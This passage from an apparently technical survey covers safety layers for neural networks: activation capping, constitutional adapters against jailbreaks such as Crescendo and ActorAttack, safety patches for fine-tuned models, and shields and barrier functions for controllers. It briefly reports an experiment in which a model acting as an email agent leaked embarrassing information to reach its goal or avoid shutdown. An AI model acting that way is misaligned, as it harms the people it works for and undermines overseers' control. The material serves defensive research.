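Activation capping applies a similar rule to a model's whole persona. In *The Assistant Axis* (2026), Lu and colleagues recorded the activations of several open-weight models while the models answered questions either as their usual assistant or as another character. They found one direction that tracks how far a model is operating as the assistant. The work came out of the MATS and Anthropic Fellows research programmes, and Anthropic's summary of it, *assistant axis*, links this direction to helpful, professional human archetypes.

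Models can drift along this axis and begin to behave in harmful or bizarre ways that are out of character. According to *The Assistant Axis*, a model's position on the axis predicts this drift, and steering toward the assistant end reinforces helpful and harmless behaviour. Capping intervenes only when the model has drifted too far. With v as the axis, scaled to length 1, and τ as the threshold, the rule is

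h ← h + (τ − h · v)v if h · v < τ,

and otherwise h stays the same. Despite its name, the cap is a floor on how assistant-like the activations may be. It is also gentler than the target rule of Herbster and colleagues, because it moves an activation only as far as the threshold and not beyond it.

Lu and colleagues set τ at the 25th percentile of positions along the axis, using 912,000 sampled answers for each model. This is close to the position of the assistant's average answer. Capping one layer had little useful effect, so they capped several at once. On Qwen3-32B, the best range was layers 46 to 53.

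*The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space* (2026) reports that thresholds set on English text do not transfer to other languages, because a model's default position on the axis varies by language. The cap alters ordinary answers in languages where the default lies below the English threshold, and where it lies far above, the model can drift a long way before the cap takes effect. An operator serving many languages would probably need to calibrate and test a threshold for each.

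### Constitutional adapters

Lowet and Kurzeja first trained adapters and steering vectors on examples of refused harmful requests and successful jailbreaks. The adapters and vectors worked poorly against jailbreaks not among the examples. They then trained on descriptions of good conduct instead, hoping this would also help against unanticipated attacks.

Their source was Claude's constitution, the document in which Anthropic sets out the values and priorities it wants its models to have. Claude Opus 5 extracted principles from it, invented situations that would test each principle, wrote texts about them, and scored the results so that weak ones could be filtered out. The corpus totals 45 million tokens, with about 2,000 conversations in which someone asks an AI for advice on a dilemma and 16,000 stories about AI characters who behave well. It contains no jailbreaks or harmful requests.

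Training on machine-written text also teaches a model the style of that text, and even harmless fine-tuning can weaken refusals. To separate the effect of the values from these other effects, Lowet and Kurzeja built a control corpus of about the same size by nearly the same process. They based it on an invented handbook on careful work, which covered topics such as balancing thoroughness with economy and contained nothing about ethics, honesty or AI.

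They trained one adapter on each corpus. An adapter of this kind, known as a LoRA, adds the product of two thin matrices B and A to a frozen weight matrix W. In Qwen3.5-4B, each of the eight matrices they adapted has about 10.5 million numbers, and the corresponding B and A have 26,624 between them. The constitutional adapter is the difference between the two trained adapters:

W ← W + α(B_C A_C − B_K A_K),

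where C stands for the constitution corpus and K for the control. They also made a version that acts on activations, in which a learned gate sets the strength of the push at each token. It too subtracts the control's push from the constitution's.

Lowet and Kurzeja think that subtracting the control adapter helps because both adapters learn the style of the documents, so the subtraction cancels the style and leaves the values. They found little support for another explanation, that the control adapter makes refusal less likely and subtracting it makes refusal more likely. The control directions were almost unrelated to the refusal vector, and applying the control adapter in reverse by itself did not strengthen the model's defences.

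#### Comparison with system prompts

On short inputs, a safety instruction in the system prompt stopped ready-made jailbreaks about as well as the adapters did. Lowet and Kurzeja suspected that the instruction worked because it was close to the attack, so they inserted up to 65,536 tokens of a 1908 book, *The Horse in History*, between the two. As the gap grew, the instruction lost its effect, and eventually the model did worse with it than without it. The adapters and steering vectors kept working, as they act at every token.

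This is an advantage for long documents and conversations, although the experiment used only one family of jailbreak and always placed the instruction before the padding. Repeating the instruction after the long text would be an easy alternative worth comparing.

The adapters also did better than the other methods against attacks that unfold over several turns. With no defense added, Crescendo succeeded 99% of the time and ActorAttack, which approaches a harmful goal through related topics, succeeded 95% of the time. System prompts lowered these rates by at most 5 points, and the refusal vector lowered them by 7 or 8. The constitutional adapter lowered them by 16 to 34 points for Crescendo and 28 to 48 for ActorAttack, depending on the training run, but Crescendo still succeeded at least 65% of the time.

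In another test, the model worked as a company's email agent and could leak embarrassing information to reach its goal or avoid being shut down. It leaked information in 39% of trials with nothing added, and in 0% to 6% with the constitutional adapter. The short safety instruction made no clear difference, but a summary of the constitution in the system prompt roughly halved the rate.

#### What the adapters cost

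At the default strength, over-refusal rose by an average of 10 to 18 points across XSTest and the hardest part of OR-Bench, about as much as with the refusal vector. Effects on other abilities were uneven. The table gives changes in percentage points and, for the trained additions, the range over three training runs. BigCodeBench tests practical programming, and BFCL tests whether a model calls software tools correctly.

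| Test | Score with nothing added | Refusal vector | Constitutional adapter | Gated version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe XSTest prompts refused | 5.0% | +10.1 | +7 to +35 | +11 to +32 |
| MMLU (knowledge) | 73.8% | −0.5 | −4 | −2 to −3 |
| GSM8K (maths) | 96.2% | −0.1 | −1 to −3 | −2 to −6 |
| BigCodeBench (coding) | 45.8% | −1.9 | −19 to −22 | −6 to −10 |
| BFCL (tool use) | 78.3% | −0.9 | −8 to −18 | −7 to −18 |

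The adapter eliminated more than 40% of the coding solutions that had passed. Lowet and Kurzeja call the losses in coding and tool use moderate, but the coding loss would be severe for a programming service. The gated version is clearly better for coding, though not for tool use.

The refusal vector's results also bear on how entangled refusal is with other abilities. When O'Brien and colleagues clamped a refusal feature on Phi-3 Mini, its MMLU score fell by up to 33 points, but a mild push toward refusal on Qwen3.5-4B barely reduced performance in knowledge, maths, coding or tool use. The models and methods differ, so the comparison is loose, but it suggests that much of the damage O'Brien and colleagues found came from how hard and crudely they steered. Over-refusal increased in both experiments, and it seems much harder to separate from refusal than arithmetic is.

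An operator can adjust α while the model is running. Lowet and Kurzeja tried values from 0.5 to 1.25 and found that defence and over-refusal both rose fairly smoothly as α increased. Against multi-turn attacks, the constitutional adapter offered a better trade-off between the two than the refusal vector at every strength they tested. A company could therefore run the adapter at low strength, or leave it off, and turn it up when a user's conversation looks suspicious, without cutting that user off.

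The differences between training runs partly reflect the same trade-off. The run that defended best against multi-turn attacks also refused the most safe XSTest prompts. The same α can therefore produce different amounts of caution in different runs, so each new adapter needs its own calibration. The effects were generally smaller and more variable on three other model families. Lowet and Kurzeja did not test models larger than 8 billion parameters or attackers who optimise against the adapter itself.

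### Patches for fine-tuned models

Two recent methods try to restore refusals that fine-tuning has already weakened, when a company may have only the finished model.

*HyperSafe* (Aliev, Hinojosa and colleagues, 2026) attaches a small side network that reads the frozen model's activations and gives each prompt a score between 0 (safe) and 1 (harmful). Prompts that score above a threshold get a refusal, and the fine-tuned model answers the rest as usual. The side network increases the parameter count by 3% to 4%. It resembles a probe but is larger and made specifically for each fine-tuned model.

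Training a new side network for every fine-tuned model would be slow, so Aliev and colleagues trained a hypernetwork, which is a network that generates the side network's parameters. Its input is the average activation at each layer over a set of calibration prompts, usually 50, which indicates how fine-tuning has changed the model. The hypernetwork must first be trained on many fine-tuned versions of the same original model, but it can then generate a side network for a new version without further training or harmful examples.

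The test covered Llama 3 8B and Qwen2 7B, each fine-tuned separately on 12 datasets that were not used to train the hypernetwork. Before the patch, the models gave harmful answers to 19% to 31% of harmful requests, averaged over the datasets for each of three benchmarks. The patch reduced the rate to below 1% for every model. Average task accuracy fell from 69.3% to 68.5% on Llama and from 73.0% to 72.8% on Qwen, though two of the Llama models lost more than 3 points.

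These are the best figures for any method in this section, but the test was easier than some others. The benchmarks consist mainly of direct harmful requests rather than adaptive jailbreaks. The accuracy tests cover subjects such as science, mathematics and news classification. They contain few harmless requests that sound dangerous, so they are a weak measure of over-refusal.

The Safety Direction Adapter restores safety by changing how strongly the fine-tuned model uses an existing direction. Han and Takahashi (2026), in *Safety Direction Adapter*, compute a difference-in-means direction v from the original safety-trained model, then add it to the weight matrices of models derived from it:

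W ← W + λv(vᵀW).

If a layer originally outputs y, the patched layer outputs y + λ(v · y)v, where v is the safety direction. With λ = 0.2, the part of the output along v becomes 20% stronger. Unlike a steering vector, the patch adds nothing when the output has no component along v, and it would also strengthen a component pointing in the opposite direction. Computing v takes a minute or two on one older graphics card, and the same patch fits every model with the same origin.

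Han and Takahashi tested it mostly on models that others had published. The table shows the average change in points, and a positive number is always an improvement.

| Original model | Resisting harmful requests | Resisting cyber misuse | Accepting harmless requests | General ability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | +8.5 | +2.9 | −2.1 | 0.0 |
| Qwen3 1.7B | +3.5 | +9.0 | −1.9 | +0.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | +1.3 | +3.9 | −4.4 | +1.6 |
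| Qwen3.5 27B | +5.6 | +3.1 | −7.6 | −2.5 |

The gains are modest on average, and three of the eight models related to Llama 3.2 1B got worse overall. The scores are also noisy. Three language models judged each answer, and all three agreed on only 22% of the answers. For some groups of models, relying on a single judge would have shown a loss in safety instead of an improvement.

Some of the side effects came from the examples used to compute the direction. Han and Takahashi's harmless set had included knowledge questions and harmless requests that sound dangerous, so subtracting the set's average made the models worse at handling both. They replaced this set with ordinary Alpaca instructions and retested two models that had begun to over-refuse more. Both now accepted more harmless requests than they had without any patch, but one model's gain in resisting harmful requests shrank from 4.6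 points to 1.6. Better examples can therefore remove some of the apparent entanglement between refusal and other behaviour, but they can also reduce the safety gain.

### Constraint or retraining?

A trained adapter fits the definition of a constraint layer, but engineers make it much as they fine-tune a model. Lowet and Kurzeja trained for 16 passes over the 45-million-token constitution corpus.

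The arithmetic does not determine whether an adapter counts as an addition to a frozen network or a change to its weights. The product BA has the same shape as W, so software can store their sum as a single matrix, and the result then runs exactly like a fine-tuned model. A fixed steering vector can also be merged into the network, as a constant added to a layer's output. Han and Takahashi call their patch a persistent weight edit, even though an operator can load and unload it as a separate file. Gated vectors, caps and side networks cannot be merged into the weights this way because their effects depend on the current activations.

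A more practical test is whether the operator can switch the addition off and get the original model back exactly. A constitutional adapter that a company stores separately and adjusts for each conversation passes this test and reasonably counts as a constraint. If the company merges the adapter into the weights and deletes the original weights, it has effectively retrained the model.

An adapter can be removed, but while it is on it can change every answer, including answers to programming questions that have nothing to do with safety. The operator therefore has to test the adapted model as thoroughly as a newly trained one. With HyperSafe, by contrast, a prompt that scores as safe still gets the original model's answer, so an operator mainly needs to check which prompts it blocks. The constitution shaped only the adapter's training text, and no component compares the model's answers with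 the constitution at inference.

Like freezing, a separate adapter cannot protect a model that anyone can download, because users can simply leave it out.

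## Layers that correct a single output

A layer that checks and corrects each finished output can rule out some unwanted behaviour, whereas steering vectors and adapters only make it rarer. To do this, the layer needs a specification that sets a precise condition on the output, such as a maximum force for a motor or a required ordering of a classifier's scores.

These layers check one output at a time. Preventing dangers that appear only several steps later requires a shield, and language models require other methods, which restrict the tokens they can generate.

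### Projecting an action onto the safe side

Dalal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018), in *Safe Exploration in Continuous Action Spaces*, added a "safety layer" to networks that learn by trial and error to control physical systems. The network's output is an action a, a list of numbers such as the thrust of two engines. Some measured quantity, such as a temperature, has to stay at or below a limit C. The layer predicts that quantity one step ahead as

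g·a + c,

where c is its present value and g describes how strongly each part of the action changes it. (The product g·a multiplies matching entries and adds the results.) A second, very small network estimates g from the current state.

When the prediction exceeds C, the layer looks for the closest action a′ that keeps to the limit:

minimise ½‖a′ − a‖² subject to g·a′ + c ≤ C.

The permitted actions all lie on one side of a flat boundary, and g points at right angles to it. The shortest path to the boundary therefore runs straight back along g, so a′ = a − λg for some number λ. Setting the new prediction equal to the limit gives

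g·(a − λg) + c = C, and so λ = (g·a + c − C)/(g·g).

If the original action was already permitted, this λ is zero or negative, and the layer should leave the action alone. The full rule is

a′ = a − λg, with λ = max(0, (g·a + c − C)/(g·g)).

Suppose a = (2, 1), g = (1, 2), c = 0.5 and C = 3. The predicted value is 2 + 2 + 0.5 = 4.5, which is 1.5 over the limit. Since g·g = 5, λ is 1.5/5 = 0.3, and the corrected action is (2, 1) − 0.3 × (1, 2) = (1.7, 0.4). Its predicted value is 1.7 + 0.8 + 0.5 = 3, exactly at the limit.

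With several constraints, the layer computes a λ for each and applies only the correction with the largest λ. This gives the nearest permitted action as long as no more than one constraint is binding at a time. Suppose a second rule requires the second number to be at least 0.5. The original action (2, 1) meets this rule, so the layer applies only the first correction and returns (1.7, 0.4), which breaks the second rule. The nearest action that meets both rules is (1.5, 0.5). Dalal and colleagues argue that assuming at most one binding constraint is reasonable for avoiding obstacles, because usually only one obstacle is closest, and corners caused no trouble in their tests.

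Those tests used four simulated tasks: moving a ball to a target in one or three dimensions, and flying a spaceship down a corridor or around a walled arena. Agents with the layer never broke a constraint in ten runs of each task, even while learning. The usual alternative, penalising an agent for approaching the walls, left many violations at every setting the researchers tried. In the spaceship tasks, agents learned to reach the target only with the layer, because without it they kept hitting walls and starting again.

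The formula guarantees only that the *predicted* value stays within the limit. If the true g in the example were (1, 3), the "safe" action (1.7, 0.4) would produce 1.7 + 1.2 + 0.5 = 3.4, well over the limit. The layer could not detect this, because it checks the action against the same faulty estimate. Dalal and colleagues set the layer's limits inside the real ones, so that the ball had room to turn away from a wall despite its inertia. For example, the ball could safely move between 0 and 1, but the layer began correcting at 0.1 and 0.9. A margin like this may also absorb small errors in the estimate, but not large ones.

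Ordinary accuracy checks may not reveal a poor estimate either. The researchers learned g from episodes of random actions. When they repeated one random action throughout each episode, the estimates became more accurate on held-out data, but the safety layer worked worse. The layer needs estimates that are accurate across a wide variety of actions, including ones a competent controller would seldom take.

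### Reordering a classifier's scores

The self-correcting networks of Leino and colleagues avoid this problem because their rules refer only to the network's input and the order of its output scores, both of which the layer can read directly. Each rule pairs a condition on the input with a requirement on the order, as in the earlier "clear of conflict" example. When the scores break a rule, the layer corrects them as follows:

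1. It collects the rules that apply to the current input and lists the alternative ways to meet them all. Each alternative is a set of comparisons, such as "score 1 must exceed score 3".
2. It tries first the alternatives that let the network's top choice stay on top.
3. It treats each comparison as an arrow from the higher score to the lower. A loop of arrows means the comparisons contradict each other, so the layer takes the first alternative without a loop.
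4. It ranks the classes in an order that fits the arrows, with the original top choice first if possible, and hands out the original scores in that order.

Leino and colleagues prove that the layer keeps the network's top choice on top if at least one permitted order does so. So if the rules never forbid the correct answer, the layer preserves all of the original network's correct classifications. If the rules do forbid the correct answer, the layer still enforces them. The proof doesn't establish how good the replacement is when the original choice was forbidden. Safety rules often state only what a classifier must not do, so several answers may be permitted when only one is sensible.

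The main test used the aircraft system from that example, ACAS Xu, in which 45 small networks replace a two-gigabyte table of advice. Earlier work had found that 36 of the 45 broke at least one safety rule. With the layer added, all 45 were safe and accuracy was 100%. ART, a method that retrains networks with a penalty for breaking the rules, also made all 45 safe, but their accuracy was about 94%.

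The 100% score does not show how good the advice is when the layer changes a network's top choice, because none of the test inputs required such a change. The test also took its "correct" answers from the original networks, which therefore scored 100% by definition. Some of the rules can require a change, such as one that permits only "clear of conflict" or a weak left turn, so enforcing it must sometimes change the advice.

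Other tests showed that the layer works with many rules and larger networks. For a network that predicts vehicle collisions, it guaranteed all 500 rules with accuracy unchanged at 99.9%, while ART guaranteed 481 rules with 96.8% accuracy. In another test, an image classifier's five highest scores had to belong to the same broad category. The original network broke this rule on about 98% of images, and the layer corrected every case without reducing accuracy. The layer added 0.77 milliseconds to a network with about 1 million parameters and 0.82 milliseconds to one with 24 million, because its computation depends on the rules and the number of classes rather than the size of the network.

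A rule that holds for every output can still fail for a decision based on several outputs. ACAS Xu has imperfect sensors, so it scores the advisories for each situation the aircraft might be in and averages the scores, weighted by probability. Suppose a rule forbids "clear of conflict" from scoring highest, and two situations are equally likely. The scores for "clear of conflict", left and right are (2, 3, 0) in one situation and (2, 0, 3) in the other, so both outputs follow the rule. But the averages are (2, 1.5, 1.5), which makes "clear of conflict" the highest. To guarantee that the final advice follows the rule, engineers would have to apply it to the averaged scores as well.

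### Why the nearest permitted output may be a poor one

Projection makes the smallest change to an output that satisfies the constraints, but this may not be the least harmful or cheapest change. Suppose a network sets two power stations to produce 50 and 40 units when demand is 100. Projection adds 5 units to each, which costs €300 if the first station charges €10 a unit and the second €50. Adding all 10 units at the first station would cost only €100, but projection doesn't select this option because its Euclidean distance from the original output is larger (10 instead of about 7.1).

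Min and Azizan (2024), in *HardNet*, compared controllers that steered a simulated vehicle around two obstacles. One started from a plan that ignored the obstacles and always took the safe action nearest to that plan. Its average cost, which combines distance from the goal with control effort, was 948. A network trained with a constraint layer in place was equally safe and had an average cost of 519. An unconstrained network had an average cost of 422 but broke the safety limits.

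Adding a correction layer only after training can lead to poor outputs. *HardNet++* (Goertzen, Alim et al., 2026) explains that training then minimises the error of the uncorrected output, which is never used, and the later correction may make that output much worse. Training through the layer instead measures the error after correction and passes the gradient back through the correction, so the network learns to produce outputs that work well once corrected. This requires the layer's output to change smoothly enough with its input for a gradient to exist.

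The evidence that this improves results is mixed. Min and Azizan's comparison did not include an unconstrained network with a layer added after training, so part of the gap between 948 and 519 may come from the poor starting plan. Leino and colleagues tried training through their reordering layer and found no clear advantage, possibly because the layer rarely changes the top choice and so leaves little for training to improve.

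*SMLE* (Francobaldi and Lombardi, 2025) compared correcting a trained network's outputs with its own method, which adjusts the network's last layer during training until a checker can find no possible violation. On forecasting and labelling tasks, correction was slightly more accurate in most cases, but it could be extremely slow. When certain pairs of labels must never appear together, finding the closest permitted set of labels is a hard combinatorial problem, and solving it for each input made inference up to 2¹³ (about 8,000) times slower. The SMLE method only doubled the running time. Networks trained only on examples that obeyed the rules could still break them, in the worst cases on more than half of the test inputs.

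### Layers the network is trained through

ConstraintNet makes it impossible for the network to express a forbidden output. Brosowsky, Dünkel and colleagues (2020), in *Sample-Specific Output Constraints for Neural Networks*, describe the permitted region by its corners v₁, v₂, and so on. The network produces one score per corner, softmax turns the scores into positive weights p that add up to 1, and the output is the weighted average

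y = p₁v₁ + p₂v₂ + …

If a region has flat sides and no dents, any weighted average of its corners lies inside it, so the output stays in the region whatever the network's parameters are. For a car following another, the region is a range of safe accelerations. If the range is −3 to 1 m/s² and the weights are 0.25 for −3 and 0.75 for 1, the car's acceleration is 0 m/s².

The corners can change with every input, and the network receives them as an additional input. Training pairs each example with many different valid regions so that the network learns to give the same answer under all of them. Separate software must compute the range, and for the car it assumes that the vehicle ahead will keep its current acceleration. Brosowsky and colleagues report no measurements of accuracy or safety, so ConstraintNet's practical drawbacks are unclear from their work.

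HardNet extends Dalal and colleagues' formula to several linear constraints at once. With one constraint per row of a matrix A, and lower and upper limits l ≤ Ay ≤ u, the corrected output is

y′ = y − A⁺r, where A⁺ = Aᵀ(AAᵀ)⁻¹.

Here r lists how far each row is above its upper limit or, with a minus sign, below its lower limit. For a single constraint, HardNet's formula is the projection derived above. In the two-rule example, where the first formula failed, HardNet moves (2, 1) to (0.5, 1), which meets both rules. That is about twice the distance to the nearest permitted action, (1.5, 0.5), because HardNet does not change the value of any constraint that was already satisfied.

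The method requires the rows of A to be linearly independent, so there can be no more rows than outputs. Min and Azizan prove that if a class of networks can approximate any continuous function, then the same networks with the layer added can approximate any continuous function that obeys the constraints. They do not prove that training will find a good approximation.

On optimisation problems with 100 variables and 100 constraints, HardNet met every constraint and came within about 1.3% of a conventional solver's result. It took 6.7 milliseconds, compared with 1,182 for the solver. Training took 22 minutes, compared with 78 seconds for a plain network. The plain network's result looked nearly twice as good as the solver's, but it violated all 50 equality constraints.

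Constante Flores, Chen and Li (2025), in *Enforcing Hard Linear Constraints in Deep Learning Models with Decision Rules*, can handle more constraints than outputs. They combine a task network, trained for accuracy, with a simple safe network whose output always meets the constraints:

y = (1 − α) × y_task + α × y_safe.

The software uses the smallest α that satisfies every constraint. If the task network's action exceeds a limit by e and the safe network's action meets it with m to spare, that constraint requires an α of at least e/(e + m), and the software uses the largest of these values. In the running example, the task network's action (2, 1) exceeds the first limit by 1.5. If the safe action is (0, 0.75), it meets that limit with 1 to spare, so α = 1.5/2.5 = 0.6 and the output is (0.8, 0.85), which meets both rules.

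The safe network is a linear function of the input. A solver finds it in advance by maximising the margin by which it satisfies the constraints over a range of inputs, and the guarantee covers only that range. In tests on power grids and a bond portfolio, the combination never broke a constraint, and its average cost was 0% to 2.35% above the optimum, compared with 9% to 49% for the safe network alone. Its speed advantage was less consistent, because an exact solver was faster on four of the six problems. For small linear problems, it may be better not to use a neural network.

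HardNet++ handles constraints with curved boundaries, such as keeping outside an oval obstacle. It replaces each curve with a straight line that matches it near the current output, takes a HardNet step, and repeats from the new position:

y ← y − Jᵀ(JJᵀ + εI)⁻¹r.

J holds the slopes of the constraints at the current output, and I is the identity matrix. The small number ε loosens the requirement to leave satisfied constraints exactly as they were, because that requirement could stop the process before it reaches the permitted region. Goertzen and colleagues prove that violations shrink towards zero under certain assumptions about the constraints' smoothness and slopes, but a small violation may remain after any fixed number of steps. When they used 500 steps to plan a vehicle's path around an obstacle, the plans' objective values were 1.4% above the optimum on average and 18% above it in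 the worst case, and small violations remained.

Goertzen, Bae and Azizan (2026), in *Scaling Up Nonlinear Constraint Enforcement in Neural Networks via Adaptive Screening*, sped up constraint enforcement by ignoring constraints that are far from their limits. On a power grid with 118 connection points and 835 constraints, the software needed an average of 21.5 of the 372 power flow limits at each step. It reached similar accuracy in 100 steps instead of 500, and its solutions cost 0.18% more than a conventional solver's. The solver took 11.4 seconds per case, but it ran on two processor cores, while the network ran on a graphics card and handled 200 cases together.

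Screening also makes the corrected output harder to reproduce. The software uses one list of constraints for all the cases in a batch, so the output for one case can depend on which other cases are in the batch. An engineer investigating a bad output may need to rerun the whole batch.

| Method | Constraints | Guarantee | Running time in tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety layer | Linear, one binding at a time | Exact for the estimated limit | A few arithmetic operations |
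| Self-correcting network | Order of a classifier's scores | Exact, or no answer | 0.26–0.82 ms added |
| ConstraintNet | Regions with known corners | Exact | Not reported |
| HardNet | Linear, no more rows than outputs | Exact | 2.7 ms, against 0.2 ms unconstrained |
| Task and safe networks | Linear, over a fixed range of inputs | Exact | 2.1–2.8 ms |
| HardNet++ | Linear or curved | Violations shrink towards zero | 34.4 ms, or 6.1 ms with screening |

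The times come from different problems and computers, so they give only a rough sense of scale. The first two methods can be added to a trained network without further training, but ConstraintNet cannot, because its network has to learn to produce weights for the corners. Formulas such as HardNet's can run on any network's output, but a network that has learned to rely on the correction may do badly without it.

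### When no output satisfies every constraint

Constraints can contradict each other. Suppose another car cuts in, and avoiding a collision requires an acceleration of −5 m/s² or lower, while a limit on automatic braking requires −3.5 m/s² or higher. No acceleration satisfies both constraints, and the proofs for most of these methods assume that this never happens.

The formulas still produce a number when the rules conflict. ConstraintNet would return a weighted average of −5 and −3.5, such as −4, and HardNet++ would return the midpoint, −4.25. Each of these values breaks both rules. The safety layer of Dalal and colleagues would enforce whichever rule the network's output broke by more. It would change an output of −4 to −5 and avoid the collision, but if the network braked harder, at −4.5, the layer would change the output to −3.5 and the cars would collide.

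Self-correcting networks return no answer when the rules conflict, which at least reveals the conflict. But Leino and colleagues point out that an unmanned aircraft cannot stop computing in mid-flight. Combining task and safe networks can reveal a conflict before deployment, because the solver will fail to find a safe network. The solver may also fail when the rules are compatible but no linear function can satisfy them over the whole range of inputs.

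Engineers can rank the rules so that when rules conflict, the software relaxes the braking limit before the collision rule. They also need to check the corrected output, because a layer that has failed still returns an ordinary-looking number. Dalal and colleagues note that critical systems often have a cautious backup controller that takes over near the limits, and a failed check could also trigger the switch to that controller.

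## Shields and backup controllers that look ahead

A backup controller is useful only if it takes over while it can still prevent the harm. Suppose a car is heading for a cliff at 20 m/s, its brakes can slow it by 5 m/s², and its controller decides once a second whether to continue or brake. The stopping distance at speed v with braking b is v²/(2b), so this car needs 400/10 = 40 m to stop.

At 65 m from the edge the controller may continue, because a second later the car will be 45 m away and can still stop. At 45 m it must brake. If it continues, a second later the car will still be on the road, 25 m from the edge, but it will go over at about 12 m/s even under full braking.

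A layer that checks each action only for immediate harm would let the car continue at 45 m and 25 m, and would first intervene at 5 m. A fixed margin, like the one Dalal and colleagues used to keep a ball away from walls, is not enough when speed varies, since the same car needs 90 m to stop from 30 m/s. The layer has to check whether the car can still avoid harm after the action. A shield does this and blocks or replaces actions that fail the check.

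### The Simplex architecture

The Simplex architecture combines an untrusted controller, which is usually complex and performs well, with a simple controller that engineers have verified and a rule for switching between them. Sha introduces the idea with a sorting program in *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*, a short position paper from about 2008. Suppose engineers can verify a slow program, Bubble Sort, but not a much faster one. The fast program may reorder the items but not change, add or delete any, and a verified component checks whether the result is in order. If the fast program is late or wrong, Bubble Sort sorts the items instead, so the final list is correct either way.

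Sorting is an easy case because software can check the finished answer before anyone uses it. There may be no way to tell whether a motor command is correct, so Simplex checks the state that the command would lead to. If the simple controller could still keep the system stable from that state, the command goes through. Otherwise, the simple controller takes over. For the car, the simple controller is full braking, which at 20 m/s can stop the car in time from any distance of 40 m or more.

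Sha gives the Boeing 777 as a working example. Its normal flight controller is sophisticated software written for that aircraft, and its secondary controller uses control laws from the Boeing 747, which had been in service for over 25 years. The normal controller should keep the aircraft within the range of conditions that the secondary one can handle.

In the classic Simplex architecture, the untrusted controller may never regain control after a switch to the backup, and nothing corrects the fault that caused the switch. The Neural Simplex Architecture, which Phan and colleagues proposed in 2019, returns control to a neural network once it is safe to do so and retrains the network while the system runs. The network is no longer frozen, but the safety guarantee still holds because it doesn't depend on the network.

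Black-Box Simplex, which Mehmood and colleagues published in 2021, removes the need to verify the backup controller in advance. At each step, the software simulates the untrusted command followed by the backup controller's plan. If the whole sequence is safe, it allows the command and stores the plan. At 65 m from the cliff, one more second at full speed and then full braking would stop the car 5 m short of the edge, so the software allows the command and stores the braking plan. At 45 m, the same sequence would overshoot by 15 m, so the software rejects the command and carries out the plan it stored a second earlier. The backup can also be a neural network, since a bad plan fails the check and the stored one remains available. The method works only if the simulation is accurate and finishes before each decision is due.

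### Computing a shield from rules

Engineers can work out a simple safety rule by hand, such as when a car must brake, but they can't do this when many rules interact. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) showed how to compute a shield automatically for a controller that learns by trial and error. One example is a tank that holds 100 litres of hot water. The controller opens and closes an inlet valve, and must keep each setting for at least three seconds to limit wear.

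The first step is to write the specification in temporal logic, which extends ordinary logic with operators for time. G means "at every step" and X means "at the next step", which here is one second later. Three of the tank's rules are

G(level > 0),
G(level < 100),
G((open ∧ X close) → (XX close ∧ XXX close)).

Under the third rule, a valve that is open now and closed a second later stays closed for two more seconds. A fourth rule does the same for opening. All four are safety rules in the technical sense that any violation shows up after a finite number of steps and nothing later can undo it.

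The second step is to build an abstraction, a simplified model of the environment with finitely many states. In the tank's model, between 1 and 2 litres flow in each second when the valve is open and none when it is closed, while between 0 and 1 litre flows out. The exact amounts need not be known. The abstraction must be conservative, meaning that it includes everything the real tank can do, though it may also include things the tank never does.

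The third step combines the specification and the abstraction into a game between the controller and the environment. The controller chooses the valve setting, and the environment chooses any flow that the abstraction permits. The controller wins if it never breaks a rule, whatever flows the environment chooses. The tank's game has 602 states, which record the water level and how recently the valve moved.

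The fourth step finds the winning region, the set of states from which the controller can always keep the system safe. *Efficient Dynamic Shielding for Parametric Safety Specifications* (Corsi, Mallik and colleagues, 2025) describes the standard procedure. It starts with every safe state, discards those where no action is certain to keep the system inside the remaining set, and repeats this until nothing changes.

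For the car at 20 m/s, the first pass discards distances below 17.5 m, because the car travels that far in a second even under full braking. The second pass discards distances below 30 m, because a second of full braking from there leads to a state that the first pass discarded. The third and fourth passes raise the limit to 37.5 m and 40 m, and the fifth changes nothing. The final limit of 40 m is the car's stopping distance, found without using the formula for it.

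The finished shield allows an action only if every outcome in the abstraction stays inside the winning region. For the tank, it prevents the valve from opening above 93 litres, because three seconds of inflow could add 6 litres. It also keeps the valve open until the level reaches 4 litres, because closing it at 3 could empty the tank before the valve may open again. Computing this shield took less than a second.

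#### Before or after the network

A shield can either give the network a list of safe actions to choose from or replace an unsafe action after the network chooses it. The second arrangement suits a network that has finished training, because the network needs no information about the shield. Alshiekh and colleagues also let the network rank several actions, so that the shield can pick the highest-ranked safe one and stay closer to what the network would have done.

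A network trained with a shield that corrects its actions may still choose unsafe actions after training, because the shield prevented their consequences during training. Alshiekh and colleagues therefore keep the shield in place once training ends.

#### Minimum interference

A shield has minimum interference if it overrides an action only when the guarantee requires it. Under the formal definition by Corsi, Mallik and colleagues, the shield may override an action only if some possible disturbance could then take the system out of the states where the shield can guarantee safety, even if the action would not actually have led to harm. For example, the tank's shield blocks the valve at 94 litres even if someone is running a bath and the level would have fallen.

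This minimum also depends on the abstraction. A coarse model groups many real states together and treats them all like the worst one, so the shield intervenes more often than it would with a perfect model. A finer model reduces these extra interventions but takes longer to compute. Minimum interference also does not determine which safe action should replace the blocked one. Corsi, Mallik and colleagues use the nearest safe action and describe how to choose the best one as an open problem.

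### Barrier functions

Safety games need a finite list of states. For systems that vary smoothly, engineers often use a barrier function h instead, which is zero or positive inside a chosen safe set and negative outside it. Suppose the state s changes at the rate m(s) + b(s)a, where m(s) is the change that happens anyway and b(s)a is the effect of the action a. The action must then satisfy

∇h(s) · (m(s) + b(s)a) ≥ −α(h(s)).

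The left side is the rate at which h changes. On the right, α is an increasing function with α(0) = 0. Well inside the safe set, h can fall quickly, but it must fall more slowly as it approaches zero, and at zero it cannot fall. If the system starts in the safe set and the inequality always holds, the system stays in the set.

For the car, let h be the distance d to the edge minus the stopping distance, so h = d − v²/10. With braking u, h changes at the rate v(u/5 − 1). If α(h) = h, the condition at 20 m/s becomes

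u ≥ 5(1 − h/20).

At 65 m, h is 25 and the car does not have to brake. At 45 m, h is 5 and the car must brake at 3.75 m/s² or more. At 40 m, h is 0 and it must brake fully. The required braking increases gradually, whereas a shield that only chooses between continuing and braking hard switches abruptly. The proof assumes continuous updates, so a controller that decides once a second needs an extra margin or a discrete-time version of the inequality.

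The inequality is linear in the action, so a projection layer can enforce it. But *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues, 2022) points out that finding h is hard for many systems, especially those with moving obstacles, and that the computation can grow exponentially with the number of quantities that describe the system.

### Replacing, projecting or masking actions

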